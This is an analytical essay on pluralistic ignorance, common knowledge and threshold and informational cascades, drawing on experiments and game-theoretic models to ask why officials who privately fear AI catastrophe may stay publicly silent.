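The best evidence that correcting a misperception can change behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia, where by custom a husband usually had the final word on whether his wife worked. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. This held both in Riyadh and in a national sample, and the men had a financial incentive to answer carefully.

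The main experiment involved 500 men in Riyadh. About 87% of them supported women working outside the home, and roughly three-quarters underestimated the support among the others in their session. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. Afterwards, each man could either take a small gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the men who had learned the true figure chose the service, compared with 23% of the others.

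Bursztyn and colleagues followed up about four months later. Among wives of the men who had learned the true figure, 16% had applied for a job outside the home and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 6% and 1% of the other wives. The correction therefore had a clear effect on job-seeking. About 9% of the first group had a job outside the home, compared with 7% of the second, but this difference was not statistically significant.

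*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns on how a mother's work affects her family. People can misjudge one another's views on one question and not on a closely related one. An official might know that her colleagues think AI is dangerous and still misjudge how many would support halting its development.

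The Saudi experiment was also a favourable case for correcting misperceptions. The men learned the views of other men from their own area, whose disapproval they probably feared, and they could act on this by quietly signing a form. An official who speaks about AI catastrophe does so publicly, and she may fear her donors or superiors more than her peers.

Miller describes an experiment that illustrates the difference. Researchers corrected students' beliefs about how often their peers took sexual risks. Over the next six months, the men reported using condoms more and the women reported having fewer partners. But neither group talked more with their partners about safe sex, although that had been one of their goals. Even with a more accurate idea of their peers' behavior, the students still had to start an awkward conversation.

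Correcting this kind of misjudgment can also help people who are not afraid of embarrassment. Australian taxpayers wrongly thought others cared less about honest tax returns than they did. Once they learned otherwise, they claimed fewer deductions than taxpayers who hadn't been told. Miller suggests they had felt like suckers for being honest. Some officials may keep quiet about AI because they think a lone warning would achieve nothing, and they might speak if they knew they had allies.

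### Climate change

The largest surveys of this kind are about climate change. In a 2022 study, Sparkman and colleagues asked more than 6,000 Americans about major climate policies. Between 66% and 80% supported each policy, but people guessed that only 37% to 43% of Americans did.

Andre and colleagues reported a similar gap in 2024. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) describes their survey of 129,902 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but people thought only 43% of others were willing.

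These figures show that large groups can be badly wrong about their own members' views, even on a subject that has been in the news for decades, but not that the error prevents action. Powdthavee and Geiger call the evidence on correcting such errors mixed, though they say corrections tend to work best where the error is large. Senators also have an easier group to judge, because each works with the other 99 senators, whereas an American has met almost none of the people whose views she is estimating.

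### What politicians get wrong

Politicians also misjudge what others think, but the best-known studies examine their beliefs about the public, not about other politicians. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American politicians for a 2018 paper. State legislators and candidates from both parties greatly overestimated how many of their constituents held conservative positions on issues such as gun control, and Republicans made larger errors. One possible reason is that Republican voters had been more likely to contact their legislators, who therefore heard from an unrepresentative sample.

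Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley's 2019 study of climate beliefs in the United States and China found that political and intellectual elites, as well as ordinary citizens, underestimated how many people held pro-climate views. But the study doesn't show that legislators misjudge one another, which the claim about AI requires.

An older story, Katz's account of Prohibition as quoted by Miller, has the same limitation. Supporters of the American ban on alcohol, which ended in 1933, tried to stop straw polls about it, and "even the politicians were fooled" into thinking the public was behind it. Once someone measured opinion, Katz wrote, Prohibition collapsed "like a punctured balloon". The polls probably don't deserve all the credit, because the country was also in the Depression by then and wanted the jobs and tax revenue that legal alcohol would bring. To the extent that the polls mattered,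 it was because politicians learned from them what voters thought.

A legislator who keeps quiet about AI catastrophe because she fears her voters needs to know what those voters think, and she can't learn that from a poll of her colleagues. She and her colleagues could all judge one another's views correctly and still keep quiet because they share a mistaken belief about the public.

Legislators might know their colleagues better than they know their constituents, since they bargain with one another constantly and their staff count votes. But vote-counters want to know how a member will vote on a bill, and few votes so far would have revealed a private fear of extinction. A party whip could predict every vote on data centers without learning which members worry about superintelligence.

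### Has anyone asked about AI?

No well-known survey measures how worried legislators, their staff or security officials think their colleagues are about AI catastrophe. The third part of the claim therefore rests on anecdotes and comparisons with students, Saudi husbands and the general public.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly measure their own worries. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which suggests that they are generally not concerned about an existential threat. If that is right, a researcher who fears extinction and believes that most of her colleagues don't may be judging them correctly. Hendrycks's remark in 2023 that people in the field wrongly thought there were only a handful of "doomers" could also be right, since a minority can be much larger than a handful.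 Testing whether researchers misjudge their colleagues would require asking them both what they believe and what they think other researchers believe.

A survey of officials would also go out of date quickly. In early 2025, a member of Congress could have gone months without hearing a colleague mention extinction. By late 2026 this was much less likely, so her estimate of how many colleagues were worried may have changed even if her own view had not.

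### How a survey could mislead

If someone surveyed a congressional committee and found that its members underestimated how many of them were worried, the result could have several explanations other than pluralistic ignorance.

People who have no idea what others think tend to guess near the middle of the scale. Suppose 90% of a group is worried. If half the members know this and the other half guess 50%, the average guess is 70%, and the group appears to underestimate its own concern. If only 10% were worried, the same behaviour would produce an average guess of 30%, and the group would appear to overestimate its concern. The average is wrong in both cases even though no member confidently held a false belief.

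This can't explain all of the evidence. In the worldwide climate survey, the true figure was 69%, but the average guess was 43%, which is below the midpoint of 50%. Schroeder and Prentice's new students placed the average student at 7.76 on a scale with a midpoint of 6, further from the middle than their own average of 6.98. The problem could affect the Saudi result more, because a true figure of 87% leaves much more room to guess too low than too high. The men who signed up their wives may have been responding to news about something they had simply been unsure of.

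People also tend to assume others are like themselves, which psychologists call projection or the false consensus effect. This can coexist with pluralistic ignorance. On the committee of 20, the 12 worried members might guess on average that 50% of the committee is worried, and the other eight might guess 20%. The worried members guess higher, as projection predicts, but both groups guess below the true figure of 60%.

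Projection becomes a serious problem when the people who answer are unusual. If only the 12 worried members return the questionnaire, and each correctly guesses that 60% of the committee is worried, a careless researcher would see that 100% of respondents are worried and conclude that they underestimate their colleagues' worry by 40 points. Officials who agree to answer questions about AI catastrophe are probably more interested in it than those who don't. Researchers must therefore compare the guesses with the views of the whole committee, which is hard when busy members ignore surveys.

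The wording of the question matters too. If researchers ask a Republican congresswoman how worried "your colleagues" are about AI, she may think of her party, her committee or the whole House. A low guess about Republicans could be correct even if most of the House is worried. She may also take "worried about AI" to mean worried about jobs or losing a race with China. It would be better to ask her how many of the 20 members of her committee would say anonymously that AI could cause human extinction, and then to ask all 20 anonymously whether it could.

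## Common knowledge: knowing that others know

Suppose a researcher finds that 12 of a committee's 20 members fear an AI catastrophe, and sends each member the result in a sealed letter. Every member reads the letter and learns the figure, but none knows whether the others opened theirs. If the chair instead reads the result aloud at a meeting, every member also knows that everyone else in the room heard it.

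A fact E is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, written K(E). Common knowledge also requires everyone to know that everyone knows it, written K(K(E)), and so on without end. The sealed letters produce only mutual knowledge, while the chair's announcement produces common knowledge.

In everyday English, people call any open secret, such as local police taking bribes, "common knowledge". In the technical sense, it may be only mutual knowledge.

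### What an announcement adds

In *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025), the psychologist Steven Pinker introduces common knowledge with Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes. Swindlers sell an emperor clothes that they claim are invisible to anyone stupid or unfit for office. He parades naked, and everyone admires the clothes until a child says he has nothing on. Pinker points out that the onlookers could already see this, but once the child said it, they all knew that everyone else knew it too.

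Before the child spoke, the onlookers were also in pluralistic ignorance, because each had reason to think the others could see the clothes. Someone could have corrected that error by whispering to each of them that the others saw no clothes either. But each would still have wondered whether the others had heard the whisper, and whether it was safe to laugh. In Andersen's ending, the whole crowd takes up the child's cry, and the emperor suspects they are right but carries on with the procession.

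People can learn something from an announcement of what they already know. A puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) shows how. In a simple version, Cathy and Mark both have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on their face and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone who does has wiped it off.

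Before the announcement, Cathy and Mark each knew that at least one face was messy. But Cathy did not know that Mark knew, because her own face might have been clean, and then he would have seen no sauce. After the announcement, she can reason that if her face were clean, Mark would realise at once that he was the messy one. When he does nothing at the first bell, she concludes that her face is messy too. Mark reasons the same way about her, and at the second bell they both reach for a napkin.

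### Two definitions

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*. He wanted to explain how people with finite minds could have an endless series of beliefs about one another. His answer was that the series can rest on a single public event. In the committee, the event is the chair reading out the figure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Lewis's account, it has to meet three conditions:

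1. Every member knows that the chair read out the figure.
2. Anyone who knows this can tell that every other member knows it too.
3. Anyone who knows this can infer that 12 members are worried.

The members must also know that they would all draw the same conclusions from the event. Every further level of knowing that others know then follows. Lewis wrote about what people have reason to believe, so nobody has to think through every level. He later regretted the word "knowledge", because what people take for granted together may be false.

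Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defined common knowledge mathematically for two people. His definition uses a list of situations, which starts with every situation that either person can't rule out. The list also includes every situation that either of them couldn't rule out if one already on the list were the actual one, and so on until there is nothing left to add. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every situation on the list. Aumann's simplest example is an event that happens while two people are both present and can see each other.

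### Two worried officials

Imagine two officials, Erin and Frank, who both fear an AI catastrophe and must decide at the same time whether to say so in public. These are their invented payoffs:

| | Frank speaks | Frank stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Erin speaks** | Both gain 2 | Erin loses 5, Frank gets 0 |
| **Erin stays silent** | Erin gets 0, Frank loses 5 | Both get 0 |

Let *p* be the chance, in Erin's view, that Frank will speak. If she speaks, her expected payoff is 2*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which equals 7*p* − 5. This is better than silence only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Frank needs to be just as confident that she will speak.

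Suppose an adviser sends each of them a private memo revealing that the other is worried. It is now mutual knowledge that both are worried. But Erin doesn't know that Frank has received a memo. If he hasn't, he may think he is alone and will probably stay silent. Even if Erin guesses there is a 30% chance that he got a memo and will speak, that is far short of 71%. Frank reasons the same way, so neither speaks.

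Erin can't rule out that Frank got no memo, and if he got none, he couldn't rule out that she isn't worried. The finished list therefore includes a situation in which she isn't worried, so by Aumann's definition it isn't common knowledge that they both are.

If the adviser tells them both in the same room, neither has any such doubt left about what the other knows. Each can now speak safely if she expects the other to speak. But they may still stay silent, because silence is still the best choice for each if she expects it from the other. They would need some further reason to expect each other to speak, such as an agreement to sign the same letter on Tuesday.

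The result also depends on Erin and Frank choosing at the same time. If Frank could join Erin the next morning, before anyone had punished her, she would need to know only that he was worried, since he would then gain 2 by joining her. She could learn that from a private memo. Common knowledge matters more when the first speaker suffers before anyone can join her, as she might if colleagues laughed at her in a televised hearing.

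### The electronic mail game

Erin and Frank may be unable to solve their problem by privately confirming each other's messages. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that under certain conditions no number of confirmations is enough.

To adapt his example, suppose there is a 51% chance that party leaders will punish anyone who speaks about AI catastrophe this month, even if two people speak together. Otherwise, the payoffs in the table apply. Only Erin finds out which is true. If it is a good time to speak, her computer automatically sends Frank a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 in 100 chance of getting lost, and a lost message ends the exchange. Each official can see how many messages their own computer has sent.

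If Frank receives nothing, there is a 99% chance that this is because it is a bad time to speak, so he stays silent.

Now suppose Erin's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, or it arrived and Frank's confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can get lost only if her message arrived, so the chance that Frank received her message is just under 50%. He will stay silent if he didn't receive it, so Erin can't be 71% sure he will speak, and she stays silent.

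Frank has the same problem if his computer has sent one confirmation and received nothing more. His confirmation probably got lost, which would leave Erin in the position just described, so he stays silent too. The same reasoning applies to any number of messages, so neither speaks even after fifty, although they could have if they had learned the news together.

Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical in his abstract, and most people would surely speak after fifty messages. The argument also works only if the loss from speaking alone is larger than the gain from speaking together. If a lone speaker lost only 1, Erin would need a 1 in 3 chance that Frank would join her, so a chance of just under 50% would be enough.

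Changing who sends the messages can also solve the problem. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players, who can then coordinate with mutual knowledge alone if messages rarely fail. If Erin knew that the adviser was sending the same memo to her and Frank, and that 99 in 100 memos arrived, she could be 99% sure that Frank had his. An email that openly lists its recipients might therefore work nearly as well as a meeting.

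Legislators often learn things in separate groups, such as parties and committees. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. A worry could in principle come up in every group's meetings without becoming common knowledge in the whole legislature.

### Why advertisers pay for the Super Bowl

The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that ceremonies and other public events help people coordinate because everyone who attends can see that others are attending. His best-known evidence comes from Super Bowl advertising.

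In 1984 Apple introduced the Macintosh in a Super Bowl advertisement that revealed nothing about how the computer worked. In Pinker's account of Chwe's argument, people were reluctant to buy an unfamiliar computer unless others would buy it too, because otherwise there would be little software for it. Viewers of the advertisement knew that millions of others were watching.

Chwe found that companies selling things people use in public, such as beer, cars and shoes, advertised more heavily during the Super Bowl than companies selling things like batteries and motor oil. They were also willing to pay more per viewer. Audience size alone can't easily explain this, because a battery company also benefits from reaching more people. But the companies chose where to advertise, and beer companies may have chosen the Super Bowl because beer suits football. Chwe controlled statistically for some other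 explanations but could not assign products to programmes at random.

### Can anyone think in infinite levels?

One objection to requiring an endless list of beliefs is that nobody thinks "she knows that I know that she knows" for more than a few steps, so by that definition nobody would have common knowledge. Paternotte (2011), in *Being realistic about common knowledge*, says that every existing account is either too demanding for people with limited minds or too weak to describe what they know.

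Pinker replies that people can work through a few levels of "I know that you know" if they need to, but usually just sense that something is "out there" for everyone to see. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) tested this idea in two small studies.

In the first, 60 people read stories about pairs of characters such as Edward and his neighbour Sally. In one version, the two were watering their garden together when a car crashed in front of them. In another, only Edward was there, and Sally's roommate told her about the crash and that Edward had seen it. After reading about the shared experience, participants were on average 88% confident that Edward believed there had been a crash, and still 73% confident that he held a belief with six levels of "she knows that I know".

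The researchers then asked whether Edward and Sally's knowledge would extend to a belief with 18 levels, which nobody could follow. When the characters had witnessed the event together, 63% of participants thought it would, compared with 23% when only one character knew what the other had seen. In the second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards seeing someone spill coffee. When the guards were in plain view of each other, 90% thought their knowledge would extend that far, compared with 18% when neither could see the other.

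Participants also made mistakes. Even when neither guard could see the other, they were 30% to 36% confident that one guard held beliefs about what the other knew. Two of the study's three authors made a similar mistake while designing it, and the third caught it. An official could likewise assume her colleagues know she is worried when she has never told them.

Coordination doesn't require certainty at each level either. Erin and Frank could both speak if each was at least 71% sure that both were worried, at least 71% sure that the other was that sure, and so on. Economists call this weaker condition common *p*-belief, where *p* is the required probability. Officials who all watched the same hearing might meet it even though one of them could have left the room at the crucial moment.

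### Experiments on coordination

Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested whether different levels of knowledge affect what people do. Their 2014 paper reports four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one scenario, participants played a baker who could profit by making hot dog buns, but only if a butcher also made hot dogs that day. They learned the day's price for hot dogs before deciding whether to make buns.

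Some participants learned the price privately from a messenger. A second group also learned that the butcher knew it, and a third learned that the butcher knew they knew it. The rest heard it over a public loudspeaker. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that about 10% of the first group made the buns, compared with just under half of the second and third groups. Participants who heard the loudspeaker were the most likely to take the risk.

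These results support the theory's main prediction, that people are more willing to take a joint risk after a public announcement. But the mathematics of the email game doesn't describe the middle groups well, since nearly half of the people in them took the risk with only a few levels of knowledge. Some worried officials might also speak without common knowledge. The experiment can't show how many, because its participants weren't risking their careers.

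The political scientist Eric Arias ran a field experiment in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico, which he reported in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (2019). The experiment used a soap opera from the community's radio station that challenged the acceptance of violence against women. Some residents received it on a CD to hear at home, while others heard it in public, where they could tell that their neighbours were hearing it too.

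Arias found no evidence that hearing the programme privately changed people's attitudes. Hearing it publicly increased their rejection of violence against women and their support for gender equality. It also made them more pessimistic about whether the violence would decline.

This experiment is closer to the case of officials, because people heard the same message and the main difference was whether they knew that others had heard it. But common knowledge may not have caused the whole effect. People who listen together can discuss what they hear, and they may also learn which answers to a researcher's questions their neighbours would approve of. The experiment was in one small community, where residents probably cared more about their neighbours' opinions than legislators care about those of most voters.

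### When people avoid common knowledge

So far, Erin and Frank have wanted to find each other, but Pinker argues in his book that people often try to prevent common knowledge. They hint, use euphemisms and pretend not to notice things, because speaking plainly could change a relationship or oblige them to act.

This may apply to officials. A minister might be comfortable if everyone in her department privately feared an AI catastrophe, as long as nobody raised it in a meeting. Once someone did, the others would expect her to have a plan, and she might not have one. So she could have reason to keep the subject off the agenda even if she knew exactly how many colleagues were worried. Telling her the number again, or telling everyone at once, would not remove that reason.

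Pinker's idea could also explain why an official would be frank at a private dinner but vague in public. She can tell many people what she thinks, separately or in small groups, and still be able to deny it. The idea is plausible here, but nobody appears to have tested it on officials and AI.

### What makes a statement public enough

An expert statement is a short public text on AI risk signed by many named experts. Publishing one isn't enough to make it common knowledge, because it may go unread. Lewis's conditions help explain which features of a statement matter for common knowledge.

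A short text helps readers take away the same message. An official who has read a 200-page report can't assume that a colleague read past the summary or noticed the same claim. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is only 22 words long, so anyone who read it probably read all of it.

**Named signatories** show who holds the view. A reader who sees Geoffrey Hinton's name on the statement learns that he is worried and that other readers can see this too. This makes it common knowledge that he signed, though readers may still doubt that AI could cause human extinction.

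A single release gives everyone the same list of signatories at the same time. If the signatories had instead voiced their concern in hundreds of separate interviews over a year, each official would have seen a different few and could not have been sure which ones her colleagues had seen.

**Wide coverage** lets readers infer that others have seen the statement. A front-page story in a newspaper that everyone in the ministry reads does this better than stories in a hundred specialist newsletters, even if the newsletters together reach just as many officials.

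Visible reactions confirm that the statement has reached people. If a reporter asks a minister about it at a press conference, everyone watching learns that the minister has heard of it. But reactions can also make speaking riskier. In 2023, when the White House press secretary laughed at a question about extinction, viewers learned that a government spokeswoman could treat the worry as a joke, and that everyone else watching had seen her do it.

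A text can become common knowledge without having all of these features. For example, a long report could become common knowledge in a committee if the chair made members discuss it line by line. Whether expert statements get officials to speak by creating common knowledge is a separate question.

### Common knowledge among whom?

A fact is always common knowledge in a particular group. Whether Erin speaks depends on what she expects Frank to do, so she needs to share common knowledge with him about their worries. She may get little help from sharing common knowledge with newspaper readers about the worries of computer scientists. These events would create quite different kinds of common knowledge:

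| Event | What becomes common knowledge | In which group |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers put an expert statement on their front pages | Certain experts are worried | Much of the public, and probably most officials |
| Members raise their hands at a closed committee meeting | Certain members say they are worried | The people in the room |
| The chair reads out an anonymous poll at the same meeting | How many members say they are worried | The people in the room |
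| Campaigners brief members one at a time | Nothing about other members | No group |
| Committee members publish a joint letter | Those members say they are worried | The committee and much of the public |

The 2023 statement belongs mainly in the first row. The Center for AI Safety sorted the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and few people in either group were serving officials.

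Campaigners who want committee members to learn one another's views might do better to brief them together than in separate meetings like those ControlAI held with UK parliamentarians. But if nobody asks a question at a joint briefing, each member may conclude that the others aren't worried.

A show of hands behind closed doors would let worried members find each other without revealing their views to voters or donors. An anonymous poll would expose them even less, but a member who learned that 11 colleagues shared her fear still wouldn't know whom to approach about a joint letter.

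In national security, secrecy can keep these groups very small. Everyone at a classified briefing may see that the others are alarmed, but they might not be free to tell colleagues outside the room what they heard. Ten such briefings could produce ten separate groups of officials, each with common knowledge of its own members' alarm but unaware of the other nine groups.

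## Cascades: when a few speakers lead many others to speak

Erin and Frank had to decide at the same moment, but most officials can wait to see who speaks first. If one of them warns of an AI catastrophe and nothing terrible happens to her, a second may follow, and the two of them may encourage a third. A cascade is a sequence like this, in which each person who speaks leads others to speak.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how such sequences start and stop, using a riot as his main example. A person's threshold is the number or share of the crowd he would have to see rioting before he joined in. It depends on everything he stands to gain or lose by joining, so two people can have the same threshold for different reasons.

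### Ten officials

Imagine ten officials who all privately fear an AI catastrophe. The first will say so in public even if nobody else has. The second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for the other nine. Their thresholds therefore run from 0 to 9. The first official speaks, which is enough for the second, and soon all ten have spoken.

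If the second official is slightly more cautious and waits for two colleagues to speak instead of one, the first official still speaks, but the second and third each see only one speaker when they need two. They stay silent, and so does everyone after them.

Suppose a group of respected scientists then publishes a warning, which makes the subject seem a little less foolish and lowers every official's threshold by one. The first official is already speaking, and the second and third now need only one colleague, so they speak too. The other seven follow.

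| Situation | Thresholds | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Second official is more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| The same group after the scientists' warning | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |
| A group with a wider gap | 0, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| That group after the same warning | 0, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 |

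The size of a wave of speakers is a very poor guide to how far anyone's beliefs have moved. Nine of the ten officials are the same in the first two groups, and the other differs by a single step, but a reporter would probably describe the first committee as in a panic and the second as having one crank. The reporter might also credit the scientists with converting nine officials, when all ten were worried from the start. In the last group, the same warning makes everyone a little more willing to speak but produces no new speakers, so the reporter would call it a failure.

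Granovetter found that the jump can be just as sudden when thresholds follow a bell curve. He modeled a crowd of 100, keeping the average threshold at 25 while gradually increasing the standard deviation. The number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

Whether a cascade starts also depends on luck. Granovetter imagined a city where 1% of people have a threshold of 0%, 1% have a threshold of 1%, and so on up to 99%. A crowd of 100 with exactly this mix would all riot. But if the crowd is a random sample of the city, there is about a 37% chance that it includes nobody willing to start, and a further 14% chance that it includes one such person and nobody willing to go second. So just over half of such crowds would have at most one rioter. By the same reasoning, many members of one parliament could speak out about AI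 while another parliament stayed quiet, even if their members came from populations with the same mix of fears and thresholds.

A cascade also depends on whom each official counts as a peer. In the original group of ten, suppose that Democrats and Republicans alternate and that each pays attention only to their own party. The first official, a Democrat, speaks. The second is a Republican waiting for one Republican to speak, and the third is a Democrat waiting for two Democrats, so the cascade ends with one speaker. Granovetter's simulations were less extreme, since people merely gave their friends extra weight, but in most of them the usual result was also a single rioter. This could matter for AI because most members of Congress who speak openly about catastrophe are Democrats, so a worried Republican may see dozens of speakers but count hardly any of them as peers.

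### Why the turn surprises even the people in it

In his work on revolutions, Kuran combined thresholds with preference falsification. A citizen who hides her dislike of the government may roughly know her own threshold, but she can't see other people's, because they are hiding their views too.

Kuran argues in *Now out of Never* that Eastern Europeans who hid their dislike of communism misled even themselves about the chances of a successful uprising. When enough people lost their fear in 1989, opposition grew explosively, and the leaders of the uprisings were as surprised as the governments they brought down.

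Kuran's earlier article gives other examples of revolutions that the revolutionaries themselves did not foresee. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that people of his age would die before revolution came to Russia, and the Tsar fell within weeks. In December 1978, Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere for him to live after April, when he would have to leave France, but the Shah left Iran in January. On Kuran's account, these men could not have made an accurate forecast, however much they wanted one, because the outcome depended on thresholds that nobody had revealed.

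If this is right, the silence of most officials about AI is poor evidence either that they will stay silent or that a cascade is near. When one official has spoken, an outside observer can't tell whether the next would speak after one more colleague did or only after ten more. The theory is also easier to illustrate than to test, because scholars mostly study movements that became large and successful, and hear less about the many occasions when someone spoke up and nobody followed.

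People's memories of what they used to believe can be unreliable. After a revolution, those who joined late have a reason to claim that they had opposed the old government for years. Similarly, a senator who begins to warn about AI when many colleagues are doing so might say she has been worried for a decade. That could be true, but it should not count as evidence of an earlier hidden belief unless she told someone at the time.

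### Leipzig

In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied one of the best-documented cascades of 1989. She recounts that East Germany had seen no mass demonstrations since 1953, when the government violently put down a revolt by 500,000 people. People in Leipzig began to demonstrate on 25 September 1989 and did so again on each of the next twelve Mondays. More than 300,000 came on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

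Kuran would say that many of these people had wanted change all along and joined as it became safer. Lohmann emphasises what they learned from the crowds. Her article *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) covers 42 Monday demonstrations, in five cycles, between 1989 and 1991. She argues that the demonstrations undermined the government by revealing some hidden information about how bad it was. A person may know that his factory is falling apart, or that the police beat his brother, without knowing how common such things are. When tens of thousands of people march, he learns that many others also have serious grievances.

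The later cycles are some evidence for Lohmann's view. If people joined only because a big crowd had made it safe, they should have kept coming while it remained safe. Instead, she writes, the demonstrations slowly died out as they had less left to reveal. A simpler explanation for some of the decline is that the protesters had got much of what they wanted, and by October 1990 East Germany no longer existed.

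Lohmann's theory also implies that bystanders learn more from some marchers than from others. Well-known radicals would have marched anyway, so bystanders learn little from seeing them. They learn more when moderates turn up, and when the crowd is larger than they expected. An official could reason the same way about AI. She learns almost nothing when a colleague who has been predicting doom for years gives another speech about it, but she might learn a good deal when a defence hawk who had never mentioned the subject calls for a halt.

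Survey evidence about the Leipzig protesters' motives may be distorted by hindsight. In late 1990, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues questioned 1,300 Leipzig residents about the protests of the previous autumn, and many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann objects that they already knew the protests had succeeded, and doubts that they would have given the same answers after a failure.

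### Cheaper speech and borrowed beliefs

An official who hears a colleague warn about AI may conclude that it is now safer to say what she already thinks. If each new speaker joins for this reason, the sequence is a reputational cascade. She may instead conclude that the danger is greater than she thought, because the colleague presumably has a reason for worrying. If people join because they infer facts from what others have done, the sequence is an informational cascade.

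Only a reputational cascade requires officials to have been worried beforehand. An informational cascade can start among people with no firm opinion, and each of them may be sincere at every stage.

The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that such a cascade can start from little evidence. To adapt their model, suppose officials decide one after another whether to warn the public about AI. They all start by thinking there is a 50% chance the danger is real. Each gets a private briefing from her staff, which has a 70% chance of being right. She also sees what earlier officials did, but not what their staff told them. Nobody punishes anyone for speaking or staying silent.

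The first official does what her briefing suggests. If the second official's briefing points the same way, she does the same. If it points the other way, the evidence is evenly balanced, so she tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two officials issue warnings. The third knows that the first had an alarming briefing and that the second probably did too. Even if her own staff have told her there is no danger, the evidence from the first two outweighs this, so she also issues a warning. The others can't learn anything about her briefing from her warning, because she would have issued it whatever the briefing contained. The fourth official and all later ones are therefore in the same position as she was.

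The formula of Bikhchandani and colleagues gives about a 25% chance that a long line of such officials will end up on the wrong side. The first official, relying only on her own staff, had a 30% chance of being wrong. Thousands more briefings would improve the group's judgement by only about five percentage points, because almost nobody's decision reflects her own briefing. A journalist who counted a hundred warnings as a hundred independent judgements would be badly mistaken.

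The same process can produce silence. If the first two officials dismiss the danger, the third will too, even if her own briefing was alarming. She reasonably concludes from her colleagues' behaviour that her briefing was probably wrong, so she has no fear of catastrophe to hide. An anonymous survey would find few worried officials, although dozens of them might have received alarming briefings. Getting these officials to speak would require getting them to compare briefings. Assuring them that it was safe to speak would achieve nothing, because they already feel safe.

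Lohmann uses the same term for a different process. The growing crowds in Leipzig revealed what people had known privately, whereas later decisions in the 1992 model conceal what people know privately.

An informational cascade is also fragile. It may rest on two briefings and a coin toss, so a single credible piece of public evidence can overturn it. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that people enforce by punishing those who deviate, which tends to become harder to break the longer it lasts. If a modest piece of news were enough to start officials talking about AI, that would suggest they had been following one another's judgement and were not afraid, but it wouldn't prove it. A small shock can also break a silence that depends on fear if the group is close to the tipping point, as when the scientists' warning took the more cautious group in the ten-official example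 from one speaker to ten. Bikhchandani and colleagues accept this, but reply that a fearful group would be near its tipping point only by chance, whereas informational cascades tend to bring people there.

Most real cascades are probably both reputational and informational. An official who hears a respected colleague speak may think both that the colleague could be right and that agreeing with him will now be easier. These effects are hard to separate from speeches alone, but anonymous surveys from before and after the cascade would help. If the cascade were purely reputational, private worry would stay about the same while publicly expressed worry rose to match it. Both would rise in an informational cascade.

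### When other speakers make it easier to stay silent

One of the best experiments on protest contradicts the assumption we have made so far, that each new speaker makes speaking more attractive to the next person.

In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) surveyed students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology about the city's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked the students whether they planned to go and what share of the other students surveyed they thought planned to go. The day before, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, which was 17%. Two weeks after the march, they asked all 1,234 students whether they had gone.

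Students who learned that more of their peers were planning to march than they had thought became less likely to go, the opposite of what we would expect if protest worked like the ten officials. Among students who had guessed too low, about 1.4% of those who learned the true figure marched, compared with 3.5% of those who did not learn it. Among students who had guessed too high, 7.3% of those who learned the true figure marched, compared with 0.9% of those who did not.

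These percentages represent very few people, since only 37 of the 1,234 students said they had marched. The larger effect comes from comparing 18 of 248 students with 1 of 113, and the smaller one was significant only at the 10% level. Still, the effects point in opposite directions in the two groups, as they should if students were reacting to what others would do. Students who wanted to please the researchers would more likely have followed the crowd.

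Cantoni and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The march may have needed a certain number of people to succeed, so a student who expected a good turnout could leave it to others. Students also thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. And someone who wants to show commitment can do so better in a small crowd than a large one.

All three could apply to officials and AI. Suppose a committee chair will hold a hearing on AI catastrophe if three members ask for one. Each worried member gains 5 from a hearing and loses 1 by asking for it. A member who expects exactly two others to ask should join them, because she then gains 4 overall. If she expects three or more to ask, she does better by staying silent, because the hearing will happen without her. So telling her that many colleagues are about to speak could keep her quiet.

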